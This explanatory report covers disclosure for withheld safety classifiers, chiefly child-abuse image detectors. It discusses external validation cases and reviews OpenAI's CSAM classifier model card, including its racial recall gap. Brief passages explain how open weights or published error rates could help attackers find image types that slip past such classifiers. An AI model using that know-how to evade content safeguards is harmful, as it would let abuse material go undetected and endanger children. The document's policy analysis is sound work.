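Developers have four main reasons to withhold a classifier: people might use the weights to evade it, the training data may be illegal or private, the classifier may be worth money, and they may be blamed for its failures. Only the fear of blame is as strong a reason to withhold error rates as it is to withhold the weights.

The concern about evasion has a sound technical basis. Casper and colleagues report that searches for a model's failures are generally stronger and more efficient with access to the weights, which helps attackers as well as honest testers. But they also report that failures found on open models often carry over to closed ones, so withholding the weights gives incomplete protection.

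Secrecy may still delay attackers. A developer that runs its classifier as a service can watch for suspicious use, close accounts and replace the model when it finds a weakness. It cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Many of the people a classifier is meant to catch have little technical skill, so an obstacle that an expert could overcome may stop them. Even a short delay could matter for new child abuse images, because they are the most likely to show a child who is still being abused.

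François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, call the secrecy argument "security through obscurity", a term from computer security. They say that experts in that field broadly agree that relying on secrecy alone does more harm than good, because attackers find the weaknesses anyway. The usual recommendation is "defence in depth", building several safeguards so that one failure isn't enough to let an attacker through. A platform can send the kinds of pictures its classifier handles poorly to human reviewers only if it knows which kinds those are.

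Defence in depth can still include secrecy as one of the safeguards. François and colleagues ask for published performance figures, not the weights, while the case for buying time is mainly about the weights. One can therefore accept both arguments and conclude that developers should withhold the weights and publish the error rates.

Detailed error rates could help an attacker somewhat. If a developer reports that its classifier misses AI-generated images more often than photographs, people who want to avoid detection learn which kind is safer for them. But a rate for such a broad category doesn't tell them whether a particular image will get through. If a very detailed breakdown seemed risky, the developer could give it only to approved customers and publish the broader figures.

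The risk of evasion does not justify withholding every classifier. OpenAI withholds the weights of its CSAM classifier, but its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes open-weight models that classify content under a policy the user supplies. Mistral has also released the weights of a safety classifier. Both companies evidently decided that the benefits of releasing those models outweighed the risk. The balance could reasonably be different for a CSAM classifier.

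### Illegal and private training data

A developer may be unable to share its training data. Some classifiers are trained on images of child sexual abuse, which are illegal to possess in most countries, and each viewing harms the children again. Others are trained on private messages or on posts that users have deleted. These are good reasons to withhold the data, but they apply to the weights only if someone could recover the data from the weights.

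Some models can leak their training data. Goyal and colleagues note that people can extract it even through an API, so withholding the weights does not remove the risk. A classifier that returns a few scores probably reveals less per query than a model that generates text or images. But the weights contain more information than the scores, so a cautious developer might refuse to release them if the classifier was trained on images of abused children.

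Developers have released classifiers without releasing the training data. CLIP-classifier, for example, learned from about 242,000 images in LAION-5B, a public collection of five billion captioned pictures. Its creators later withdrew the collection after an outside investigation found thousands of suspected abuse images in it. This case supports both release and withholding, because publication let outsiders search the data and find the images but also made them available to anyone who downloaded the collection.

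The legal restrictions also limit what an outsider could do with the weights. Leu and colleagues measured only false alarms, not how many explicit pictures the classifiers missed, because they had no reliable collection of such pictures and had ethical concerns about downloading one. Most researchers could test a CSAM classifier on harmless pictures but could not lawfully hold the abuse images needed to measure recall. Open weights alone would leave the most important error, missed abuse images, unmeasured, which is why François and colleagues propose that a trusted body test classifiers on images that only it holds.

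A developer can still publish error rates, since they contain no images. OpenAI published them in November 2026 for a classifier it had trained and tested on restricted case material.

### Commercial value and the market for abuse-image classifiers

Training a good classifier is expensive, and a competitor could use released weights without paying for the work. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) attributes much of AI companies' growing secrecy to competition. It adds that some companies have gained users by releasing their models, because customers can check the performance themselves.

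Customers can check very little about classifiers that detect new child abuse images. François and colleagues counted fewer than five commercial products in April 2026. Most of the outside classifiers that platforms disclosed using were either Thorn's Safer or Google's Content Safety API. Thorn's *Proactive Solution for CSE and CSAM Detection* lists Vimeo, Patreon, Slack and Bluesky among the companies that trust its tools. OpenAI has used Thorn's classifier on files people upload to ChatGPT, according to its *combating online child sexual exploitation abuse*.

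Some developers train a classifier directly on confirmed abuse images. Others combine a nudity detector with a model that estimates age, which avoids training on illegal material. The combined method can miss an image in which the child's face is hidden or the nudity is not explicit, while a classifier trained on abuse images may recognise it from other signs.

François and colleagues say that a platform's safety engineer typically can't find out which method a vendor uses or compare error rates on AI-generated images, on video or across skin tones. A platform that buys two products as a precaution may not know whether both use the combined method. If they do, they could miss many of the same images. Without this information, some organisations set the wrong thresholds or assign reviewers badly, and others give up on the tools. François and colleagues add that a lack of technical information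 has halted several child-safety programmes in the European Union. François and one of her co-authors work for ROOST, which builds free safety tools and has an interest in a more open market.

They attribute the lack of information to a lack of competition. Elsewhere in AI, vendors compete for developers' attention with hundreds of models, and those that documented their models won trust. Child safety has few vendors and few buyers, and changing vendor is costly, so a vendor loses little by publishing nothing.

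Classifiers for new abuse images have also often been prohibitively expensive and difficult to obtain, according to ROOST. OpenAI offers approved organisations a free alternative, so lost sales can't be its main reason for withholding the weights, though it may still want to keep its methods from competitors.

The commercial argument against publishing a classifier's error rates is much weaker than the one against releasing the classifier itself. A competitor who knows the miss rate knows how well the classifier works, but not how to build one. A vendor with poor results would lose customers if it published them, but those customers would be better off knowing.

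### Blame and liability

No classifier catches everything, so a company that publishes a miss rate for child abuse images admits that its product fails some children. Rodriguez and colleagues name the fear of criticism or legal liability as a major obstacle to disclosure. Casper and colleagues give the same reason for developers' reluctance to give access to auditors, who might discover poor performance or careless management. The fear applies to publishing error rates and also to releasing weights, which would let outsiders find the failures themselves.

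This fear is not purely selfish, because an imperfect classifier can still find children nobody would otherwise have found, and a company that expects to be punished for publishing honest figures might stop offering it. But the failures exist whether or not the company publishes them, and a platform can't compensate for failures it doesn't know about.

The first company to publish evaluation results takes the largest risk, because its figures will look bad compared with perfection and there are no competitors' figures to put them in context. François and colleagues call this a "tragedy of first movers", in which each company has a reason to wait, so nobody publishes. They propose starting with imperfect evaluations and stating their limits. ROOST puts some pressure on companies through Coop, its free system for reviewing flagged material, which displays a model card for every outside classifier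 it connects to, even if the fields are empty.

OpenAI's card is an early test of how people treat a company that discloses first. Rodriguez and colleagues criticised the large racial differences in recall that the card revealed, but they credited OpenAI for publishing them and noted that nobody could tell whether other classifiers were better. However, these were sympathetic readers, some of whom had campaigned for such cards, and they wrote eight days after publication, when it was too early to expect a lawsuit. They also cited research showing that greater transparency reduced racial bias in other kinds of image recognition, which suggests that criticism can lead to better products.

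The law can give developers more or less reason to withhold information, depending on who bears the burden of proof. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test that starts from a presumption. Suppose a developer says that its classifier misses at most 10% of harmful items, and an auditor with only 20 such items finds that it misses four. A classifier with a miss rate of exactly 10% would miss four or more about 13% of the time, so the auditor could not reject the claim by the usual 5% standard, even though the measured miss rate was 20%.

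If the law instead presumed that the claim was false, the developer would have to supply the evidence. By the same standard, it would have to show that its classifier caught every one of at least 29 harmful items, or missed only a few of a larger number. The developer would then benefit from handing over a lot of data, whereas it benefits from handing over little when the law presumes that its classifier is good enough.

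## What science expects when a model is not released

Scientific journals normally put the burden of proof on whoever makes a claim, so a researcher who reports that a model is accurate should give others the means to check. But journals now publish papers on models that companies have not released. Three disputes over such models show how much outsiders could still check. Two of the models screen for disease and, like safety classifiers, can miss cases or raise false alarms.

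### Three kinds of check

Other researchers can rerun the original analysis on the same data to see whether they get the same numbers. They can repeat the study from its written description, which means training a new model. Or they can test the finished model on data from another source, which medical researchers call external validation.

People often confuse these checks, partly because the vocabulary is unsettled. Many researchers call rerunning "reproducibility" and repeating "replicability", but *Reproducibility of Machine Learning* (2023) counts replicability, and even generalisability, as dimensions of reproducibility. A complaint that a study is "not reproducible" can therefore refer to any of the three checks, and withholding the model affects each of them differently:

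| Check | What it needs | Effect of withholding the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the analysis | The authors' code and test data, and the model or its saved outputs | Blocks it, unless the authors share the saved outputs |
| Repeat the study | A full description, similar data and enough computing power | Does not block it |
| External validation | The finished model and new labelled data | Blocks it for anyone who can neither query the model nor use it |

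Rerunning an analysis can expose a calculation error, but it would give the same inflated score if test items had leaked into the training data. Repeating a study shows whether the method works for other researchers, but it produces a different model, which may be better or worse than the original.

External validation is easy when developers share their models. *Meta-repository of screening mammography classifiers* (2021) presents software that sets up published breast-cancer models, runs them on a data set the user chooses and calculates the usual accuracy figures. The software depends on researchers contributing their models.

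### Google's breast-cancer model

In January 2020, Scott McKinney and colleagues at Google and its partners published a paper in *Nature* on a model for detecting breast cancer in mammograms. They compared the model's results with doctors' original decisions. On American mammograms, the model's false-positive rate was 5.7 percentage points lower than the doctors' and its miss rate was 9.4 points lower. On British mammograms, the differences were 1.2 and 2.7 points. The researchers released neither the code nor the model.

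That October, *Nature* published an objection by Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020), *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*. They accepted that the model was promising but said that the missing code and detail undermined the original paper's scientific value. Google's system combined three networks, and the critics listed the settings needed to retrain them, such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. Of the 16 entries that applied, eight were missing and one was unclear. The original paper also left out the settings for augmentation, the random changes developers make to training images to add variety.

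Google had said that the training code depended too heavily on its internal tools and hardware to be released. VentureBeat reported that the company also cited the licences on its two data sets and the sensitivity of patient records. Haibe-Kains and colleagues proposed an alternative for each obstacle and wrote that, without any of them, the paper was "a promotion of a closed technology". If the code would not run elsewhere, Google could still have published it for people to read. If the images had to stay private, it could have released the model's prediction and the correct label for each case. If that was also impossible, Google could have given a few independent investigators access to verify the analysis.

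McKinney and colleagues replied in the same journal and published an addendum with more detail about the training, but they still declined to release the model. They argued that liability for medical AI was unsettled, so unrestricted access might put patients, doctors and developers at risk. They also argued that developers needed to earn a return, as makers of drugs and medical devices do, and that the weights might reveal information about patients in the training data. Developers of safety classifiers give much the same reasons.

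The critics were right about the missing settings, and Google in effect conceded this in the addendum. The critics' case for releasing the code is weaker if the aim is to know how accurate the model is. Training code without the licensed images would not have recreated Google's model, and a model that another team trained on other images could not have confirmed Google's error rates. The suggestion to release predictions and labels deserves more attention than it got. Outsiders can use such a file to recalculate the error rates at any threshold and check the statistics for mistakes, though only on the cases the developer chose. The developer of a withheld safety classifier could publish one too.

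*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, March 2026) reported a much larger test of a newer version of the model, using mammograms from 115,973 women at five screening services of Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The model flagged 54% of the cancers found within 39 months, against 44% for the first doctor or radiographer to read the images. Its false-positive rate was slightly higher, at 5.7% against 4.8%. When the researchers counted only the cancers that screening had found at the time, the model flagged 91%. Readers need to know which cancers were counted to interpret either the 54% or the 91%.

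Kelly and colleagues then connected the model to two of the services, without letting it affect any woman's care. They had set the threshold using mammograms from around 2016, and by late 2023 it no longer suited the newer images. The model would have called back 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while first readers called back 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the researchers changed the threshold, and the model's rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%. The model still ranked cancers above healthy cases about as well as it had on the older images, so most of the problem was the threshold. Changes in equipment probably contributed. In the older data, the model called back 10.9% of women imaged on a newer type of machine and 6.3% of those imaged on the type it replaced.

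This is good evidence about the model, but it is not fully external validation, because Google's researchers ran the study together with NHS hospitals and universities. Images from two of the five services had also been used earlier to train the model or set thresholds, although the researchers replaced every woman whose own images had been used. Other teams can apply for the images, which takes between 2 and 12 weeks, but they would still need the model.

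### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if treatment starts early. Epic Systems, which sells the patient-record software that many American hospitals use, built a model into that software to warn staff which patients are likely to develop sepsis. Epic developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters (Healthcare IT News, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*) from three health systems between 2013 and 2015 (Healthcare Innovation). Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, but Epic kept its workings proprietary.

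Researchers at one of those hospitals, the University of Michigan's, compared the scores that the model had given patients there between December 2018 and October 2019 with what happened to the patients. They published the result in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The study covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays, and sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays.

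The main measure was the AUC, the area under the ROC curve. It equals the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. The AUC was 0.63 at Michigan, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documents.

At the threshold the researchers examined, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 hospital stays with sepsis, or 67%. It still flagged 18% of all stays, and about one flag in eight was correct. Alerts are most useful for patients whose treatment is late, and the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

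Epic responded that a higher threshold would reduce false alarms and would be appropriate for doctors and nurses. That is true, but a higher threshold could only have increased the number of missed cases, and the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold.

A better explanation for the gap is that the two sides had counted different things as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but it had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not meaningful to hospitals or patients. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so the model could score well by detecting that treatment had begun. Someone with only Epic's figures could not have seen either problem.

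The researchers didn't need the model's weights for any of this, because Epic's software was already scoring their patients and the hospital's records showed who became ill, whether or not the model had raised an alarm. A user of a withheld model who also knows the true outcomes can validate it externally without its release. But the Michigan results came late, after hospitals had relied on the model for about three years. Epic had released the model to hospitals in 2018.

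One user's result may not apply to another. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that external tests of the same model found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, the top of the range reported by its developer, Epic. A hospital that read only the study with the highest AUC would have thought Epic's claim was confirmed.

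Epic released a second version in 2022. It is trained on a clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. In February 2026 Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at four health systems that use it, on 227,091 patient encounters. To compare the sites fairly, they found the threshold at each one that gave a recall of 60%:

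| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% recall (scores run from 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False-positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

This time the developer's claim held up. Epic had told the researchers in a video call that its own tests gave AUCs between 0.83 and 0.86, and the AUCs at the four sites were close to that range or above it. On the same patients, the first version's AUCs were between 0.65 and 0.84. Most of the new version's alerts were still false alarms. A threshold that gave 60% recall at Michigan would have flagged far more patients than necessary at Emory, so a vendor could not sensibly recommend the same one for both.

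The results probably overstate the new version's performance somewhat. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour to a patient without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time, 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. They also identified sepsis partly from orders for cultures and antibiotics, so patients whose sepsis went untreated were counted as not having it. An alert may also prompt a doctor to place those orders, but Wong and colleagues found no significant rise in recorded sepsis after the new version arrived, which makes this problem less likely to be serious.

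The weaker model remained in use after external validation. Epic reported that by August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals between them were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

A social network would find it harder to test a withheld safety classifier than these hospitals did to test Epic's model, because it has the scores but usually lacks the outcomes. Most patients with sepsis become visibly ill and receive treatment that leaves a record, but a hateful post that the classifier misses may leave no trace unless someone reports it. The network would have to draw posts at random and pay people to label them. If 0.7% of posts are hateful, as on Twitter in 2022, it would need to label about 14,000 to find 100 hateful ones. A large company could afford that. It would also need to be willing to publish the results, and its contract would have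 to allow it. University hospitals have more reason to publish than a business does.

### AlphaFold 3

The third dispute was about access to AlphaFold 3, a tool that many biologists wanted to use. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs described the model in *Nature* in May 2024. It predicts the shapes of proteins and how they fit together with other molecules, including drugs. The paper included pseudocode, an outline of the program that a computer cannot run, but no working code or weights.

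Researchers could submit their own proteins through a free website, at first up to ten times a day and only for non-commercial work. This query access allowed some external validation, but the website accepted only a short list of small molecules. Outsiders therefore could not use molecules of their own choice to test one of the paper's most striking claims, that the model predicted how drug-like molecules attach to proteins better than specialised software did.

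More than 1,000 scientists signed an open letter of protest. They said that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months, and that the paper disclosed about as much as a company announcement would. Roland Dunbrack, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, said he asked for the code during the review and did not receive it.

*Nature* defended the decision. Its editors said they consider several factors when authors ask to withhold code, including the risk that others could misuse it to cause biological harm. They also argued that companies fund most of the world's research and development but publish little of it in journals, so a strict rule might leave the public knowing less. This argument has some force, since a paper with a detailed method and a limited website is better than nothing. It is weaker if the company wants the credibility of a *Nature* paper enough to accept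 stricter terms, and later events suggest that DeepMind could have accepted them.

Within days of the protest, DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months. It published the code on 11 November 2024 and began giving the weights to academics who applied for them. The terms prohibited commercial use and training similar models on the model's predictions. Academics could now run the tests that the website had prevented, but drug companies, which had the most direct interest in the claim about drugs, still could not. In the meantime, several other groups had begun building their own versions from the published description. Their work showed that the method could be repeated, but it did not measure the accuracy of AlphaFold 3 itself.

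### What journals and conferences require

As a condition of publication, *Nature* requires authors to make their data, code and materials promptly available to readers "without undue qualifications". Authors must tell the editors about any restrictions when they submit and state them in the paper. Reviewers may ask for code that is central to the main claims, and the editors may reject a paper without it, though they published the AlphaFold 3 paper without its code. *Science* asks authors to deposit their code in a public repository. It allows rare exceptions for security or commercial interests, but the authors must then agree with the editor on another way for people to reproduce the work.

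Both policies mainly concern code, which is separate from the trained model. *Availability and transparency of artificial intelligence models in radiology* examined 268 studies in leading radiology journals and found that no journal required authors to share the model and only one, *Radiology*, required them to share code. Of the 21 deep-learning studies in that journal, 14 shared their code but only two shared the model. Journal rules evidently influence what authors share, and authors seldom share more than the rules require.

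Across all the journals, 11.5% of deep-learning studies shared a model, compared with 73.3% of studies that used traditional regression. A regression model is a short formula, so authors often publish all of it when they print their results. The first Epic model was also a regression and could have fit in a table, so its size was no obstacle to release.

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has authors complete a checklist that reviewers see. In the 2025 checklist, NeurIPS encourages authors to release code but tells reviewers not to reject a paper just for lacking it, unless the code is central to the contribution. It does expect authors to give others some way to reproduce or verify the results. For a closed model, limited access can be enough, such as access for registered users. For models with a high risk of misuse, NeurIPS also asks whether authors have described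 safeguards for responsible release, such as usage rules, restricted access or safety filters.

A paper on a withheld safety classifier could satisfy this checklist by offering approved researchers query access. Authors may also answer "no" to a question and explain why, which the organisers say is not in itself grounds for rejection. The question about misuse applies to released models, so it does not cover what authors owe readers when they judge a model too risky to release.

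The most relevant rules for classifiers come from medicine. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 reporting guideline, lists what a paper on a prediction model should include, whether the authors built the model or are testing someone else's. Authors should report where the data came from, how they defined the outcome, how they handled missing data and how well the model performed, with margins of error and results for important patient groups. They should also give enough detail about the model for others to apply it to new patients and evaluate it. They can do this with a formula, code, a saved model or an API, and should state any restrictions, such as the model being proprietary. A 2025 extension, TRIPOD-LLM, adapts the list to studies of large language models.

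Wong and colleagues followed the TRIPOD+AI reporting guideline when they tested Epic's second version. They could not publish the model, but they reported how they identified sepsis, which patients they excluded and how results differed between hospitals. Readers can therefore see why the AUC might be too high, which they could not do with Epic's original figures. But the guideline covers reporting, so a paper can follow it closely while describing a model that nobody outside the company can run.

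None of these rules apply when a company describes its classifier only on its own website, as is the case for most commercial safety classifiers.

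## Model cards

A company that describes a classifier only on its own website can still follow a reporting standard. The best-known standard for trained models is the model card, which Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018; presented at a conference in 2019). At the time, developers had no standard way to describe how well a model worked, and the documents that came with models contained little about performance, proper uses or pitfalls. Mitchell and colleagues compared model cards to TRIPOD, the medical guideline that TRIPOD+AI later updated.

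### The original proposal

Mitchell and colleagues had in mind a record of one or two pages for each released model. The format doesn't require public weights, though. One of their two example cards described the toxicity classifier behind Perspective, which outsiders could only query, and the other described a model that detects smiles. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) counts nine sections in the proposal. For a safety classifier, they would contain roughly this:

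| Section | Contents for a safety classifier |
|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, version, date, type of model |
| Intended use | Suitable uses, such as ordering images for human review, and unsuitable ones, such as closing accounts automatically |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and conditions that may affect accuracy |
| Metrics | The error rates, how the developer calculated them, and the threshold |
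| Evaluation data | The source of the test items and their labels |
| Training data | The same for the training items, or at least the mix of groups if the rest is confidential |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data and possible harm to people |
| Caveats and recommendations | Known gaps and further tests |

Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to report results separately by group and by condition because an average can hide a serious failure. For example, a classifier might detect 61% of abusive images of children in one group and 88% of those of other children. If that group appears in a tenth of the images, the overall recall is 85%, which doesn't reveal the gap.

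They also asked for results on combinations of groups and conditions. These invented counts show the number of harmful images that a classifier finds in each of four sets of 100:

| | Group A | Group B | Recall, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 95 | 85 | 90% |
| AI-generated images | 85 | 55 | 70% |
| Recall, both kinds | 90% | 70% | 80% |

A card with only the totals would show a recall of 70% for group B and 70% for AI-generated images, but not the 55% where the two overlap. However, each split leaves fewer test items per result. With 100 images, the 55% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so a developer that wants to report many combinations needs a large test set.

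The model card format leaves developers a lot of freedom. *Position* (2026), an August paper on fairness tests for generative models, points out that the format only recommends reporting results by subgroup and does little to make versions comparable. It proposes a "fairness card" that documents the evaluation instead of the model, requires subgroup results and includes the evaluation date. Developers would also have to report how much the results vary between runs, which would be useful for safety classifiers built on language models because they can give different answers to the same input.

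Model cards are now common in most of the AI industry. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, hosts more than two million models, and François and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that most have some form of documentation. Developers have accepted the custom, but the documentation could be anything from a full card to a few lines, so readers may not usually get error rates. The large AI companies also publish "system cards", which describe a whole product, including the safeguards around the model.

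Child-safety classifiers had no such documentation in April. François and colleagues wanted cards for CSAM classifiers to compare performance on photographs and AI-generated images, and to give error rates by skin tone, gender, age and region. Some classifiers look for grooming, in which an adult gradually wins a child's trust in order to abuse them. Their cards should say whether the training conversations were real or synthetic, and how the classifier handles several languages. A card for a self-harm classifier should explain how it separates discussion of self-harm from encouragement, because flagging too much puts young people who are looking for help under surveillance, while flagging too little misses real crises.

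### OpenAI's card for its CSAM classifier

OpenAI published the first model card for a CSAM classifier on 16 November 2026, the day it announced the classifier in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. The classifier scores how likely an image is to show abuse and separately signals whether an abuse image may be AI-generated. Newsroom America reports that, according to OpenAI, the second signal is a first for a widely available tool. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) helped design, train and evaluate the classifier, using access-controlled data from past cases. The classifier therefore appears to learn directly from abuse images rather than combine a nudity detector with an age estimate.

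The card has more than twenty headings, including definitions, data composition, duplicate removal, partner tests and known limitations. Removing duplicates is especially important for this material because offenders repeatedly share the same images, often cropped or compressed, and a careless split would leave copies of training images in the test set.

OpenAI reports both an offline and an online evaluation. An offline evaluation runs the classifier on stored images labelled by whether they show abuse, so the developer can measure recall. An online evaluation uses images from a live service, which are more realistic but not all labelled.

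NCMEC's case files are probably the best source of labelled abuse images that an American company could use, but an image normally enters them after a person or tool has detected it. Images that existing methods tend to miss are probably under-represented, so a classifier's recall may be higher on past cases than on everything people upload.

### Recall by race

The card's most troubling result is a racial gap in recall. Rodriguez and colleagues give the recall of the main detection signal on abusive images, from which the other two rows follow:

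| | Images tagged as Black | Other reported racial groups |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 61.3% | 84.5% to 90.3% |
| Miss rate | 38.7% | 9.7% to 15.5% |
| Missed per 1,000 abusive images | 387 | 97 to 155 |

The gap in recall is 23 to 29 points. The classifier missed abusive images tagged as Black 2.5 to 4 times as often as those of the other groups. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that abuse of Black children may be more likely to go undetected, if the test set resembles real cases.

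The precision of the 61.3% depends on the sample size. The 95% margin of error would be about ±17 points with 30 images tagged as Black, ±10 with 100, and ±3 with 1,000. Chance could therefore explain a gap of 23 points only if one of the groups was very small. However, these margins assume that the images are independent, and an abuse case often produces many similar pictures of the same child. A thousand images of 20 children provide much weaker evidence about other children than a thousand images of a thousand children.

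The racial tags are imprecise too. Rodriguez and colleagues object that American racial categories don't measure physical traits, and a classifier responds to skin tone and lighting, not race. If some tags were wrong at random, the real gap would probably be larger than the measured one, because each group's result would include some images from other groups.

Recall alone doesn't show what is wrong. The classifier may be unable to tell abusive from harmless images of Black children, or it may separate them well but give both lower scores, so that more of the abusive ones fall below the threshold. The second problem is easier to fix, and resembles what happened to Google's breast-cancer model at two British screening services. False-positive rates for each group would help to distinguish the two, because a classifier with the second problem would also raise fewer false alarms on images of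 Black children.

The training data are a plausible cause. OpenAI depends on other organisations for its data, and Rodriguez and colleagues expect that classifiers trained on other collections, such as Britain's Child Abuse Image Database, would perform differently. They also think it reasonable to expect similar biases in other CSAM classifiers, because researchers have found such biases in text moderation and image filtering. This remains an inference because no other developer has published comparable figures.

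The card also reports weaker results on images of the youngest children, according to ROOST, and states that OpenAI has not tested the classifier on video. The first gap is serious for a platform where images of very young children circulate, and the second for one that hosts video.

### The comparison with OpenAI's existing tool

OpenAI's estimate that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool, while finding about as many abusive ones, came from images that people had uploaded to ChatGPT, according to AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026). Many different results fit this description. Here are two, supposing that the existing tool flags 1,000 images:

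| | Existing tool | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Images flagged | 1,000 | 520 |
| Precision if 100 flagged images are abusive | 10% | 19% |
| Precision if 400 flagged images are abusive | 40% | 77% |

With 520 flags, the new classifier can find at most 520 abusive images. If it finds as many as the existing tool, the existing tool's precision was at most about 52%, so at least about 48% of that tool's flags were false alarms.

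The comparison does not show what share of abusive images each tool missed. Suppose each tool found 100 abusive images. If people had uploaded 110, each tool missed 9%, but if they had uploaded 400, each missed 75%. The two tools may also have found different images, in which case running both would catch more than either one alone.

With the new classifier, reviewers would have about half as many flagged images to check but would see roughly as many abusive ones. It would therefore save them time without doing much to reduce their exposure to traumatic material.

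Even high precision in the offline evaluation would not have predicted the precision on real uploads. ROOST reports that the card explains why the two can differ greatly. The main reason is usually that abusive images are much rarer among real uploads.

### What the partner tests measured

OpenAI also published results from three early users, who tried the classifier on their own material. Newsroom America gives one figure for each, and each figure measures something different:

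| Partner | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| fal | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new abuse images | Precision above a high threshold |
| invideo AI | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | How often the company acted on a flag |
| SafetyKit | The classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children | Recall on one kind of content |

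The three results measure different things, so they don't show that the classifier worked best for SafetyKit and worst for invideo AI. invideo AI's figure of one in four is not a precision, because the company may have had reasons not to ban someone after a correct flag. SafetyKit's result is the only recall of the three, but it covers only drawings and animations, and a recall of 90% is easy to reach with a low threshold if false alarms don't matter. The summary gives neither the number of images behind each result nor the thresholds.

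These tests are still valuable as a modest form of external validation, because the images came from outside OpenAI. But OpenAI chose the partners and published the results, and a partner with poor results would have had little reason to publicise them.

Other approved organisations can run similar tests through OpenAI's API, though mainly of precision. OpenAI's guide to its moderation tools tells users never to submit known CSAM, and says that approved organisations can use the classifier to check images for potential CSAM. An organisation therefore can't measure recall by sending a set of confirmed abuse images through the API. It could save the score of each new upload and look up the scores of images that investigators later confirm as abuse, much as the Michigan researchers did with Epic's sepsis scores. But this would leave out abusive images that nobody discovers, so it would probably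 overestimate recall.

### How a platform can use the card

A platform can use published error rates to match the threshold to the number of people it has for reviewing images. Suppose that it receives a million images a day, of which 100 are abusive, and that its staff can check 300. These rates are invented:

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Abusive images flagged | False alarms | Total to review |
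|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 85% | 0.1% | 85 | 1,000 | 1,085 |
| Higher | 70% | 0.01% | 70 | 100 | 170 |

The lower threshold flags more of the abusive images, but it produces far more flags than the staff can check. If they checked 300 of the 1,085 at random, they would find only about 23 of the abusive images, compared with 70 at the higher threshold. They could avoid most of this loss by checking the highest-scoring images first. Without the card, the platform would learn about the problem only after the queue had filled up.

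A platform can also add human review where the classifier is weak. Since OpenAI has not tested the classifier on video, a platform shouldn't treat a low score on a video frame as evidence that the video is safe. The racial gap is harder to correct this way because a platform would need another model to guess the race of the child in each image, which would introduce new errors and raise legal questions. Lowering the threshold for every image is simpler. It would recover many of the missed images if their scores are just below the old threshold, but few if their scores are near zero.

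Finally, customers can ask for fixes. Rodriguez and colleagues say people should expect OpenAI to investigate the causes of the racial gap and show improvement. A later card with results on the same test images would show whether the gap had narrowed, provided OpenAI had not trained the new version on those images.

Overall, the assessors view the card favourably. They say it discusses the trade-off between precision and recall in substantial detail, and they find the sections on evaluation and limitations especially useful. They also write that users now have, for the first time, the critical information they need to use a child-safety system as effectively as possible. That is too generous, because platforms still don't know how often the classifier will fail on their own images. Two of the assessors also have a stake in the card's success. Mitchell was first author of the original proposal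 for model cards, and François is the founding president of ROOST, whose review tool Coop supported the classifier from its launch.

### What a card cannot establish

Even an excellent card reports tests that the developer designed. OpenAI chose the test images, the groups and the partners, and outsiders cannot use the card to run the tests on new images. A developer can make these choices in good faith and still produce figures that don't apply elsewhere, as Epic did with its first sepsis model.

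Readers can't confirm that a model card's figures are correct from the card alone. They can check whether the figures are consistent, because a formula links recall, precision, prevalence and the false-positive rate. This check would expose some arithmetic mistakes, but not mislabelled images, undetected duplicates or a bad result that the developer left out.

OpenAI seems to accept that a model card is not enough, since it calls for shared, independent benchmarking of CSAM classifiers in its own card, according to ROOST. François and colleagues propose a trusted testing body that would return its results in a standard format, and developers could then put those results in their cards.

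### What a card for a withheld classifier should include

A card can still vary from nearly useless to very informative. Readers who can't run the classifier themselves need at least the following:

- The origin of the test set, including who collected the items, from where and when, who labelled them and what definition of harm they used. A list of what the developer has not tested, such as video or other languages, belongs here too.
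- The prevalence of harmful items in the test set. With it, a reader can work out a missing false-positive rate, which equals recall × p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision, where p is the prevalence. A recall of 85% and a precision of 90% sound good, but if half of the test items were harmful, the false-positive rate was 9.4%. On a million harmless images, that means 94,000 false alarms.
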